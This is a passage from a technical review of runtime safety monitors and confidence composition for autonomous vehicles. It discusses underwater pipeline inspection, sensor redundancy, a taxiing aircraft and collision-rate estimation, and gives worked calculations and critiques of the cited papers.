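The fault detector classifies the state of the thrusters once a second into one of 22 classes: normal operation, a weak vertical thruster, and five levels of damage to each of the four horizontal thrusters. The monitor uses a second network to turn each reading into features. This network is trained to place readings of the same class close together. The monitor's nonconformity score is the "class centre" ratio that Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested on traffic signs.

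The monitor computes two numbers for each diagnosis from the resulting p-values. "Credibility" is the p-value of the predicted class. The paper defines "confidence" as 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class, which is not the probability that the diagnosis is right. If the predicted class has a p-value of 0.60 and the next best has 0.05, credibility is 0.60, confidence is 0.95, and the diagnosis looks sound. If those p-values are 0.02 and 0.01, confidence rises to 0.99 even though the reading resembles none of the classes. The monitor therefore compares a weighted combination of both numbers with a threshold.

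If the monitor accepts a diagnosis of mild damage to a thruster, the software reduces the thrust of the opposite thruster to match. If the damaged thruster is below 50% efficiency, the software switches off both thrusters. If the monitor rejects the diagnosis, the software makes no change. The monitor prevents needless changes to a healthy vehicle, but it can't detect a fault that the detector has missed, and an unfamiliar fault may lead to no response.

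The fault detector was wrong on 16% of readings during test missions with sharp turns. The table compares two ways of rejecting doubtful diagnoses. The error rates are calculated from the paper's recall and rejection figures.

| Method | Diagnoses rejected | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0% | 16.0% |
| Softmax output of at least 0.99 | 81.2% | 3.9% |
| Monitor | 12.5% | 5.5% |

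The monitor was useful because it rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and fewer than 2% of the right ones. The paper's summary is harder to interpret, as it compares two different measures under the name "recall". The 84.05% for the detector alone is the share of all readings diagnosed correctly, while the 98.37% for the monitored version is the share of correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. The comparison with softmax also depends heavily on the threshold of 0.99, since a lower one would have rejected fewer diagnoses.

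The calibration data are another weakness. Stojcsics and colleagues recorded 349 simulated runs, shuffled the individual readings, and used 80% for training and 20% for calibration. Readings taken one second apart could end up in different sets, so the calibration set was probably too similar to the training set.

To test the whole system, they ran 60 missions with a horizontal thruster fault, three for each of 20 fault classes. Without a response to the fault, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of them within the 150-second limit. With the fault detector and monitor, it failed to finish six. On average, the system responded 2.4 seconds after the fault began.

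A better monitor would not have prevented the six remaining failures, which all involved severe damage to one of the two rear thrusters. The system identified these faults correctly and switched off the thrusters as designed, but the vehicle still couldn't complete the course in time.

The vehicle's average distance from its intended path also fell, from 5.75 to 1.99 metres across all 20 fault classes. The paper gives averages of 1.63 and 1.69 metres but is inconsistent about which one is for the vehicle that responded to faults. Its detailed results yield 1.63 metres only if we leave out the two classes in which every mission failed.

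### Monitoring the vessel's motion

A vehicle can also check whether it is moving normally, without examining its sonar images. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, built a monitor that does this using a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the vessel and predicts its behaviour. One network predicts the next 60 seconds of motion from the last 60 seconds of control settings and motion. An autoencoder trained on normal voyages then reconstructs the predicted motion, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm, ideally before the vessel reaches the unusual state.

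They tested the monitor in simulation on two cargo ships, a small surface craft and two underwater vehicles. In one experiment, they added random errors to the position readings of four of the vessels for two minutes at a time. The AUROC ranged from 0.94 to almost 1.00, depending on the vessel and the size of the errors. The monitor did worst on the Mariner, one of the cargo ships.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms. With the threshold set to detect 95% of abnormal states, the monitor flagged 16.6% of normal states in the worst case and 0.7% in the best. At one state per second, that is about ten false alarms a minute in the worst case and 27 an hour in the best. In another experiment, Isaku and colleagues turned the rudder further than in the training data, and the monitor raised more false alarms for the cargo ships during sharp turns, which resemble the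 fault.

For actual use, Isaku and colleagues set the threshold at the average reconstruction error in training plus three standard deviations. They say this favours catching abnormal states over avoiding false alarms, but raising a threshold reduces false alarms and catches fewer abnormal states. The monitor may therefore miss more abnormal states than they intended.

On the pipeline vehicle, this kind of monitor might detect a strong current or a damaged fin, but it would be less likely to detect a mistake by the sonar network. If the network reported the pipe 10 metres further away than it was, the vehicle could turn smoothly towards it, and every speed and angle would look normal.

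## How can several monitors be composed into one calibrated confidence?

The underwater vehicle could have one monitor for its position and heading and another for how it responds to its fins. If the first outputs a confidence of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the planner needs a single number to decide whether to continue the inspection. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin and colleagues derive this number from a safety proof. Engineers prove that the vehicle is safe under explicit assumptions, then build a calibrated monitor for each assumption and combine the outputs with a function that matches how the assumptions are logically combined.

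### From a proof to a list of assumptions

A verification assumption is a statement assumed without proof in the safety proof. The proof for the underwater vehicle uses reachability analysis. A program called Verisig takes a set of starting positions and headings and computes a region containing every state the modelled vehicle could reach from them. If no state in that region involves a collision or a lost pipeline, the modelled vehicle is safe from every starting point in the set.

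In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions behind this proof:

- A1: The vehicle's current state is one of the starting points for which the proof succeeded.
- A2: The vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- A3: The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a fixed bound.
- A4: The errors in the distance and heading relative to the pipeline stay within fixed bounds.
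- A5: The obstacle detector doesn't miss an obstacle.
- A6: The obstacle detector doesn't report an obstacle that isn't there.

To find out which of these matter when, engineers take each assumption in turn and work out how its failure could lead to an accident, much as they would for a broken part in a traditional hazard analysis. If the detector reports an obstacle, it hasn't missed one, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. With $D$ for "the detector reports an obstacle", the condition for safety is

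$$F = (\neg D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5)\;\vee\;(D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6).$$

The formula printed in the position paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.

The software can read $D$ directly, so only one half of the formula applies at any moment. If each assumption holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all six hold together 74% of the time, and the four that matter when the detector reports no obstacle hold together 81% of the time. Requiring all six would therefore make the vehicle more cautious than it needs to be for the proof to hold.

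The proof connects the monitors to safety. An alarm about an unfamiliar image has no fixed relation to an accident, as the painted-lines experiment showed. But if $F$ holds, the proof rules out an accident. For any monitor output $M$, it follows that

$$P(\text{safe} \mid M) \;\ge\; P(F \mid M).$$

A calibrated confidence in $F$ is therefore a lower bound on the chance of staying safe. The actual chance may be higher because a vehicle can stay safe even when an assumption fails. For example, if the vehicle is 30 metres from the pipe, in the middle of its permitted range, a distance error slightly above the assumed limit will probably do no harm.

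The inequality can fail if the engineers leave an assumption off the list. A proof might depend on an unstated assumption that the speed of sound in water is constant, and then no monitor would check that assumption. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. They found gaps in how researchers state assumptions about starting conditions, sensing, perception and neural networks, and called for better reporting and testing.

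A program can also derive the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the perception network as a black box and computes which network outputs the rest of the system can tolerate without violating the safety requirement. A monitor can then check the network's estimates against this assumption while the system runs.

### Turning an assumption into a number

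The vehicle can't observe the true distance to an obstacle, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that A3 holds.

For A1, the monitor can use a state estimator, which combines many sensor readings into a probability distribution over the vehicle's position. Suppose the proof succeeded for distances of 20 to 40 metres from the pipe, and the estimator gives a normal distribution with a mean of 38 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres. The mean is inside the proven range, but the probability that the true distance is also inside it is only 0.69. For A2, Ruchkin and colleagues planned to compare the vehicle's response to a series of commands with the model's prediction. Engineers then calibrate each monitor's output on recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held.

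Assumptions about the same component tend to fail together, because one blurred sonar image can cause several kinds of error at once. The position paper therefore recommends one probabilistic model for all the assumptions about a component. It combines the results only across components, whose failures are more often independent.

### Five ways to combine the outputs

Suppose the two monitors output $m_1 = 0.9$ and $m_2 = 0.5$, and $F$ requires both assumptions to hold. Ruchkin's group compared five composition functions. The simplest is the product:

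$$C = \prod_i m_i.$$

Here it gives 0.45. The product is the natural choice for "all assumptions hold", because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

The inverse-variance average gives more weight to less variable monitors. If $v_i$ is the variance of monitor $i$, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_i m_i/v_i}{\sum_i 1/v_i}.$$

With variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the result is 0.82.

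A power product raises each output to an exponent before multiplying:

$$C = \prod_i m_i^{\,w_i}.$$

An exponent near zero almost eliminates a monitor's effect, and an exponent above 1 strengthens it. With exponents of 0.5 and 1, the example gives 0.47.

Logistic regression adds up the weighted outputs and converts the sum to a probability:

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i m_i)}}.$$

With $b=-6$ and weights of 4 and 5, the result is 0.52.

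Sequential Bayes starts with an initial probability $c_0$ that $F$ holds and updates it with each monitor's output. In its simplest form, which treats the outputs as independent once we know whether $F$ holds, the update is

$$c_k = \frac{c_{k-1}\,P(m_k \mid F)}{c_{k-1}\,P(m_k \mid F) + (1-c_{k-1})\,P(m_k \mid \neg F)}.$$

Suppose $c_0$ is 0.6. If the first monitor's output is twice as common when $F$ holds as when it doesn't, the probability of $F$ rises to 0.75. If the second monitor's output is 0.4 times as common when $F$ holds as when it doesn't, the probability then falls to 0.55.

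The choice depends partly on the available data. Engineers can use the product without running the two monitors together, so a sonar company and a fin manufacturer could test their monitors separately. The average requires only a variance for each monitor. Logistic regression and sequential Bayes require joint data, meaning recorded runs that include every monitor's output and whether $F$ held. A power product also requires joint data if engineers fit its exponents instead of choosing them by hand.

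Averaging is a poor way to estimate the probability that all assumptions hold. That probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely assumption, but a weighted average is never below the smallest monitor output, so with calibrated monitors it tends to be too high. If two monitors output 0.95 and 0.10, the plain average is 0.525, but the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.10. More monitors make the problem worse. Ten independent assumptions that each hold 90% of the time will all hold only about 35% of the time, but the average is still 0.9.

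Inverse-variance weights are meant for noisy measurements of one quantity, such as three readings of the same depth, but here each monitor measures something different. If engineers compute the variance from each monitor's outputs, a monitor that always outputs 0.7 has a variance of zero and receives all the weight.

Engineers can still inspect each monitor's output, whichever function they use to combine them. If the composed confidence drops because the fin monitor's output dropped, the vehicle can switch to a controller that relies less on the fins. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest such responses as future work.

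### How large can the error be?

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the observed frequencies with which the two assumptions hold when the monitors output $m_1$ and $m_2$. Suppose the monitors are never off by more than $e_1$ and $e_2$, which are their maximum calibration errors. If the first assumption and its monitor are independent of the second assumption and its monitor, both assumptions hold with a frequency of $p_1p_2$. The largest gap arises when both monitors output 1 and the true frequencies are $1-e_1$ and $1-e_2$, or the reverse. It follows that

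$$|p_1p_2 - m_1m_2| \;\le\; e_1 + e_2 - e_1e_2.$$

With errors of 0.05 and 0.10, the product is off by at most 0.145. By a similar argument, the expected calibration error of the product is at most the sum of the two monitors' expected calibration errors. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ bound only the monitors' overconfidence, the same expression bounds the product's overconfidence.

Ruchkin's group proved its bounds only for two monitors. The argument above extends to any number of independent monitors, with a limit of $1-\prod_i(1-e_i)$. But for ten monitors with an error of 0.05 each, this limit is 0.40, which is too loose to be of much use.

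The independence condition applies to the assumptions as well as the monitors, and conditions at sea can easily violate it. A storm that stirs up mud and strengthens the current can violate A2 and A4 at once, even if their monitors share no hardware.

The end-to-end bound takes the last step, from assumptions to safety. If the composed confidence $c$ overestimates the probability of $F$ by at most $e$, then

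$$P(\text{safe} \mid C = c) \;\ge\; c - e.$$

This step follows from the proof, so it doesn't require an independence assumption. With the product and the monitors above, a confidence of 0.90 would guarantee at least a 75.5% chance of staying safe.

To limit the error in the other direction, engineers also need the probability $r$ that the vehicle stays safe when $F$ fails. If this probability doesn't depend on the composed confidence, and $q$ is the true probability of $F$, then

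$$P(\text{safe} \mid C = c) = q + (1-q)\,r.$$

Suppose $c$ and $q$ are both 0.5, so the confidence in the assumptions is perfectly calibrated. If the vehicle survives 60% of the cases in which an assumption fails, its actual chance of staying safe is 0.8. The composed confidence therefore underestimates that chance by 0.3. This is acceptable for a planner that must be cautious, but one that returns to the surface whenever the confidence drops below 0.6 would abandon many missions that would have gone well.

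The monitors also check the assumptions only up to the present, while the proof covers the next 30 seconds. A fin that works now could stick a moment later, and the confidence accounts for that only if the engineers included the chance of new faults.

### Making a monitor more cautious

Because overconfidence can cost the vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues also calibrated their monitors with weighted Platt scaling. Ordinary Platt scaling fits its two parameters by minimising a loss that treats both kinds of error alike. The weighted version multiplies the loss by a number $w$ whenever the assumption failed. If $a_i$ is 1 when the assumption held and 0 when it failed, the loss is

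$$L = -\sum_i \big[\,a_i \log m_i + w\,(1-a_i)\log(1-m_i)\,\big].$$

For a group of similar cases in which the assumption holds with frequency $p$, the output with the lowest loss is

$$m = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}.$$

With $w = 1$ the output equals $p$, so the monitor is calibrated. With $w = 4$, a frequency of 0.8 produces an output of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.95 produces 0.83. The heavier penalty makes the monitor underconfident, which explains why in the underwater study it removed the position monitor's overconfidence but more than doubled its expected calibration error. The ranking of cases hardly changes, because Platt scaling normally preserves the order of the outputs.

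Multiplying the outputs of cautious monitors compounds their underestimates. If two independent assumptions each hold 80% of the time, both hold 64% of the time, but the product of the two cautious outputs is 0.25.

### The underwater vehicle and the mountain car

In the underwater study, each of the 194 simulated runs had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin, which violates A2. The task was to predict whether the vehicle would stay 10 to 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds.

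Alone, the two monitors predicted safety with AUROCs of 0.796 and 0.659. Combining them by taking the product gave an AUROC of 0.821, and sequential Bayes gave 0.917. Logistic regression had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.079. The best function for combining the monitors therefore depends on whether the planner uses the confidence to rank situations or as a probability.

The product's gain over the better monitor is only 0.025, which may be chance because the 3,880 samples come from 194 runs. The gain from Bayes is large enough to take more seriously, and it probably comes from the joint data. The product is the same whether the first monitor outputs 0.9 and the second 0.5 or the other way around, while Bayes can learn that a low output from one of them is a much stronger sign of danger.

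Bayesian composition also learns how often faults occurred in the simulation. Suppose safety depends only on the fin, which works in two thirds of the runs, and the composed confidence is 0.5. The monitors' outputs must then have been half as likely with a working fin as with a stuck one. If a real fin sticks in one mission out of 1,000, the same outputs give odds of 999 × 0.5 to 1 in favour of a working fin, or a probability of 0.998. An operator who used the simulated frequencies would get alarms from a vehicle that is almost certainly fine. The product has the same problem, because engineers calibrate the separate monitors on the same mix of runs.

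The other case study used the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Tuning the monitors conservatively did not improve the product of their outputs in this study. The tuning adjusts each monitor separately, so it can't reliably correct errors that come from how the assumptions fail together. For example, if exactly one of the two assumptions fails every time, calibrated monitors might each output 0.5. Their product is then 0.25, but the probability that both assumptions hold is zero.

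Both case studies are simulations. They support the claim that a composed confidence can predict safety better than a single monitor, at least for the simulated faults. They can't show how often assumptions fail at sea, or whether the engineers listed every assumption.

### A probability for every state

The framework uses a proof that either succeeds or fails for each starting state. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky, Ruchkin and a colleague, 2023) replaces the proof with a probability of staying safe. The same four people wrote the position paper.

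Their method divides the possible states into small boxes. The model allows a move from one box to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second, so it includes every movement of the real system and some that can't happen. Sensor errors enter the model with the frequencies observed in simulation. For every box $s$ and control action $u$, a program then computes the lowest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. It stores the results in a table $G$. While the system runs, the monitor looks up each state the estimator considers possible and weights the results by the estimator's probabilities:

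$$\hat P = \sum_s P(s)\,G(s,u).$$

Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.7 to a state with a safety of 0.99 and 0.3 to a state with a safety of 0.60. The monitor outputs the weighted average, 0.873. If it used only the most probable state, it would output 0.99.

The test used two simulated water tanks that drain constantly while a controller fills one at a time. A tank fails if it runs empty or overflows. Computing the table entries for 51,005 combinations of water levels and commands took about 24 hours on a server with 80 processors. A tank failed in 74 of 500 trials. In the table below, "ECCE" is like the expected calibration error but counts only overconfident groups of outputs.

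| Input to the monitor | ECE | ECCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the estimated distribution | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Whole estimated distribution | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True water levels | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

Using the whole distribution improved every measure compared with using its average. But the very low calibration errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because failures were rare. The monitor looked ten steps ahead and each trial had 50 steps, so only about 3% of the samples came shortly before a failure. A monitor that always output 0.97 would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.029. The AUROC is better evidence that the monitor distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones.

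Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the monitor is never overconfident if the model never overestimates safety, the state estimator is calibrated, and the monitor's output adds no information about safety once the true state is known.

The proof needs stronger calibration than the paper's definition requires. The definition considers each state separately: when the estimator gives a state a probability of 0.5, the system must be in that state half the time. Suppose three states have safety probabilities of 0, 1 and 0.5, and the estimator divides its probability equally between states 1 and 2, between 1 and 3, or between 2 and 3, each a third of the time. If the true state is always 1 in the first case, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, every state is the true one in half of the cases where it received 0.5, so the estimator meets the definition. But in the first case the monitor outputs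 0.5 and the system always fails. The guarantee would hold if the whole distribution were calibrated. A Bayesian filter with a correct model, like the one in the tanks, satisfies this condition, but a neural network may not.

The other condition is hard to prove for a camera or a sonar. The movement model is conservative by construction, but the perception model reproduces average errors, and nobody knows in advance which way to shift them to make the model conservative. Ruchkin's publication list, *Conference Papers*, includes a 2025 paper by members of the same group on conservative perception models, and another paper on conformal error bounds that vary with the vehicle's state. Such bounds could replace the fixed ones in assumptions such as A3 and A4.

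### A small car on a real track

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines two anomaly scores into one confidence on a physical car. The experiment doesn't test the 2021 framework directly, because it didn't use a safety proof or the five functions above, but it does show what happens to two monitors when a real vehicle responds to its own mistakes.

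The car is a DonkeyCar, a small hobby vehicle that drives by camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A network predicts from one image whether the car will be close enough to the centre line up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera, which the car itself doesn't use, provides the correct answers. The image score $\rho$ measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs recent images. The motion score $\delta$ measures how unusual the steering commands and the predicted motion are. Both run from 0 to 1 and raise the temperature that the calibrator applies:

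$$T = T_k\, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}.$$

Here $T_k$ is the ordinary temperature for a prediction $k$ frames ahead. If $T_k = w_\rho = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a confidence of 0.95 stays at 0.95 for a familiar image and drops to 0.75 when $\rho$ reaches 1.

Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on artificially altered recordings. They then tested the car in darkness and with blurred images, random steering and throttle errors, and processing delays, none of which resembled those alterations. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the four conditions.

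| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration, the best existing method tested | 0.184 |
| Average over nine versions of the image | 0.162 |
| The same average, with the motion score | 0.148 |
| The same average, with the image score | 0.116 |
| The same average, with both scores | 0.116 |

Once the calibrator had the image score, adding the motion score made no measurable difference, even for steering faults. A steering fault pushes the car off its usual path, so the camera soon records views that the autoencoder can't reconstruct well. The two scores therefore respond to the same events, a case the bound for the product doesn't cover. If one fault lowered two monitors' outputs to 0.5 each, their product would be 0.25 only because the same chance of trouble was counted twice.

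This may not hold for the pipeline vehicle, which moves slowly along a fairly uniform seabed. Its sonar images could look normal for some time after a fin sticks. Mao and colleagues likewise expect a separate motion score to matter where faults don't show up in the images. On the track, adding that score raised the AUROC for detecting steering and throttle errors from 0.813 to 0.843.

Their statistical tests make the improvement over the other methods look more certain than it is. The 20 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from four conditions and five divisions of the calibration data, with the same test recordings each time. The differences in the table are still large compared with the spread between the five divisions, which was below 0.01 for every method.

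Like ordinary temperature scaling, this correction can't make a wrong answer right. In darkness, the network's AUROC for predictions 50 frames ahead was 0.547, barely above chance, so even a calibrated confidence would contain almost no information about what the car will do next.

Each test involved only one kind of fault. Ruchkin, in *CPS*, describes a project to estimate confidence in safety under one or several anomalies, using small racing cars as test vehicles. A dark track combined with a steering fault would be a harder test of composition, because the image score could already be at its maximum before the steering failed.

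## What other ways are there to combine components, and what if they fail together?

Suppose the underwater vehicle is inside its proven range of positions 90% of the time, and its fins respond as the model predicts 90% of the time. How often both conditions hold depends on how often the failures coincide. If they never coincide, something is wrong 20% of the time, so both conditions hold 80% of the time. If they always coincide, both conditions hold 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, both conditions hold 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which is close to the minimum.

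With redundant sensors, independence gives a figure close to the highest possible value instead. If a car needs only one of two sensors, and each works 90% of the time, the probability that at least one works is 0.9 if they always fail together and 1 if they never do. Independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. For any two events with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the limits are

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1) \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min(p,q),$$

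$$\max(p,q) \le P(A \vee B) \le \min(1,\,p+q).$$

A shared cause such as fog moves the true values away from the independence figures. Suppose there is fog 10% of the time, and a camera and a lidar each work 95% of the time in clear air and 45% of the time in fog. Each then works 90% of the time overall. If their failures are independent within each kind of weather,

$$P(\text{both work}) = 0.9\times 0.95^2 + 0.1\times 0.45^2 = 0.83,$$

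$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 0.9\,(1-0.05^2) + 0.1\,(1-0.55^2) = 0.97.$$

If two sensors each work 90% of the time but tend to fail together, both might fail about 3% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. A car that needs only one working sensor is then less safe than the independent calculation predicts. A car that needs both is slightly safer, because both work about 83% of the time instead of 81%.

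In their paper on confidence composition, Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent "is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". For assumptions that must all hold, the fog example points the other way, because the shared cause makes the product more cautious. The product is overconfident when assumptions tend to fail at different times. Their warning does fit redundant sensors, for which they use

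$$P(A_1 \vee A_2) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) - P(A_1 \wedge A_2).$$

If the product underestimates the last term, the result is too high.

Monitors that detect the fog avoid much of this problem. If both output 0.95 in clear air and 0.45 in fog, their product is about 0.90 in clear air and 0.20 in fog, which is right in both cases. The error comes from monitors that output 0.9 in all weather. Ruchkin and colleagues also mention copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen dependence, but leave them for later work.

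### Redundant sensors and common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components at once. Such failures weaken a popular argument for redundancy, which assumes that components fail independently. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), two independent sensing channels that each fail with probability $p$ fail together with probability $p^2$. With the paper's illustrative value of $p$ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

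*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses similar reasoning to reduce testing. To show that dangerous sensing mistakes have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, engineers would need around 10⁹ examples for the whole system, but only around 10⁵ if they can test the redundant parts separately. The paper maintains that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, but notes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. The weather might affect them differently, for example by hiding a car from the camera and making the lidar report an object that isn't there. The two sensors would then miss the same car less often than their shared weakness suggests, but engineers would have to measure this.

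Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured it for pairs of small image classifiers. If each network fails with probability $p$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \approx p^2 + \rho\,p.$$

If two networks each fail with probability $p = 0.001$ and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes this 11 times as frequent. With a correlation of 0.6, the second network prevents only about 40% of the first one's failures.

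The experiments used pairs of networks trained on handwritten letters and on small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. With separate training images it fell to 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network's design or starting weights made almost no difference. On the letters, the networks with nothing in common were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of the letters, but the measured correlation implies about 6.5%.

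Errors coincide partly because some images are harder than others. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore grouped the images by the entropy of the two networks' outputs. The correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25 among the images with the highest entropy, which is still too high for the errors to be independent. It was close to 1 among the images with the lowest entropy. Wrong labels might explain part of this, since two networks that correctly read a mislabelled letter both count as wrong.

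A training penalty for shared errors could reduce the average error correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Giving the networks different two-dimensional views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent networks. These are toy problems, and the errors of a real camera and radar may well be less correlated.

The correlation also determines how much redundancy can reduce the testing needed. In the most favourable case considered, direct evidence that a perception system is safer than human drivers requires 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise that to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

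A failure in perception can also make a failure in planning more likely. In some simulations, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) sets the failure rate of the driving policy to 10⁻³ when perception fails, compared with 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ when it detects the hazard correctly and on time. If perception misses one hazard in 10,000, this adds only 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate, but if fog makes it miss one in ten, the overall rate rises to about 10⁻⁴.

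### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

Some researchers model the whole system's behaviour instead of multiplying separate confidences. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) defines an assurance measure as the probability that a component or system has a stated property. Its example is an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by camera, like the one in the experiments with dirt on the lens.

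For the network that estimates the distance from the centre line, they predict the error of each estimate with Gaussian process regression, which assumes that images with similar features have similar errors. Let $e$ be the known errors on the training images, $K$ the matrix of similarities between those images, and $k$ the similarities between the new image and each of them. The predicted error has mean and variance

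$$\mu = k^\top K^{-1} e, \qquad \sigma^2 = k_0 - k^\top K^{-1} k,$$

where $k_0$ is the variance before any training. (The variance formula printed in the paper omits one factor of $k$.) Suppose there is one training image with an error of 1 metre, and $k_0 = 1$. A new image with a similarity of 0.9 has a predicted error of 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a similarity of 0.1, the prediction is 0.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost the same as knowing nothing. From this distribution, engineers can compute the probability that the error stays within a required limit.

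Asaadi and colleagues trained the model on 600 simulated images from clear and overcast days at noon. On other images from these conditions, 68% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so errors of more than two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as predicted. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog and at 6 p.m., which suggests that the model could also detect unfamiliar conditions. However, Asaadi and colleagues report no detection rate, and the model shares the weakness of other monitors that rely on a network's features.

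An accurate distance estimate doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays near the line. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, therefore built a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how a system changes from one moment to the next. It divides the aircraft's true position into nine intervals across the runway and works as follows:

1. Start with a probability for each interval.
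2. Predict the next position from the current one and from the distance and heading that the camera network sent to the controller.
3. Update the probabilities with the new image, using 280 decision trees trained to recognise the position, and with a signal that indicates whether the image is unfamiliar.
4. Add up the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 metres of the centre line.

The model can also look ahead six steps of 0.33 seconds by repeating the prediction without new images. Suppose the aircraft is within the limit with probability 0.95, has a 5% chance of leaving it at each step, and does not return once it leaves. After six steps, the probability that it is still within the limit is 0.95 × 0.95⁶ = 0.70. The claim of safe taxiing fails when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 0.3, so this forecast would just cross the threshold. The software translates the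 measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the model with a simple check of whether the camera network's own estimate was within 2 metres. The top three rows are for one camera network, and the other two are for a second network trained under different conditions.

| Simulated conditions | Safe positions recognised, camera network | Violations detected, camera network | Safe positions recognised, Bayesian model | Violations detected, Bayesian model |
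|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

On the overcast day at 12:15, the camera network's estimate missed almost every violation. The model caught almost all of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. Some of this improvement may come from the decision trees, which are in effect a second perception system, trained separately on about 37,000 images. Both systems use the same camera, so an obstruction on the lens could still cause errors in both at once.

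### ReSonAte: from hazards to a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often an accident would happen under current conditions. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of hazard analysis, with threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers between them may stop one event from leading to the next.

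In their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and vehicles in the road. The main driving network, which uses cameras, is the barrier that should slow the car. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and automatic emergency braking by radar is the remaining barrier before a collision. With the current state written as $s$, the rate of collisions from one threat is

$$R(\text{collision} \mid s) = R(\text{threat} \mid s)\prod_i \big(1-P(b_i \mid s)\big),$$

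where $P(b_i \mid s)$ is the probability that barrier $i$ works. The rates for different threats are then added.

Suppose a vehicle blocks the road once every two minutes, the driving network handles 95% of these cases, and the emergency brake handles 90% of the rest. The collision rate is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025 per minute. If a monitor detects blur and the driving network's success rate falls to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.02 per minute. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) converts a rate $\lambda$ into the probability of an accident within time $t$, which is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. Over ten minutes, the probability is 2.5% with a clear camera and 18% with a blurred one.

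The success rate of the driving network depends on seven monitor outputs. Six indicate whether each of three cameras is blurred or covered, and the seventh comes from an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar scenes. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations with one threat at a time and estimated the effect of each blur or obstruction signal separately. If the car lost control in $k$ of $n$ runs with a blurred camera, the estimated success rate is

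$$P(b \mid \text{blur}) = 1-\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

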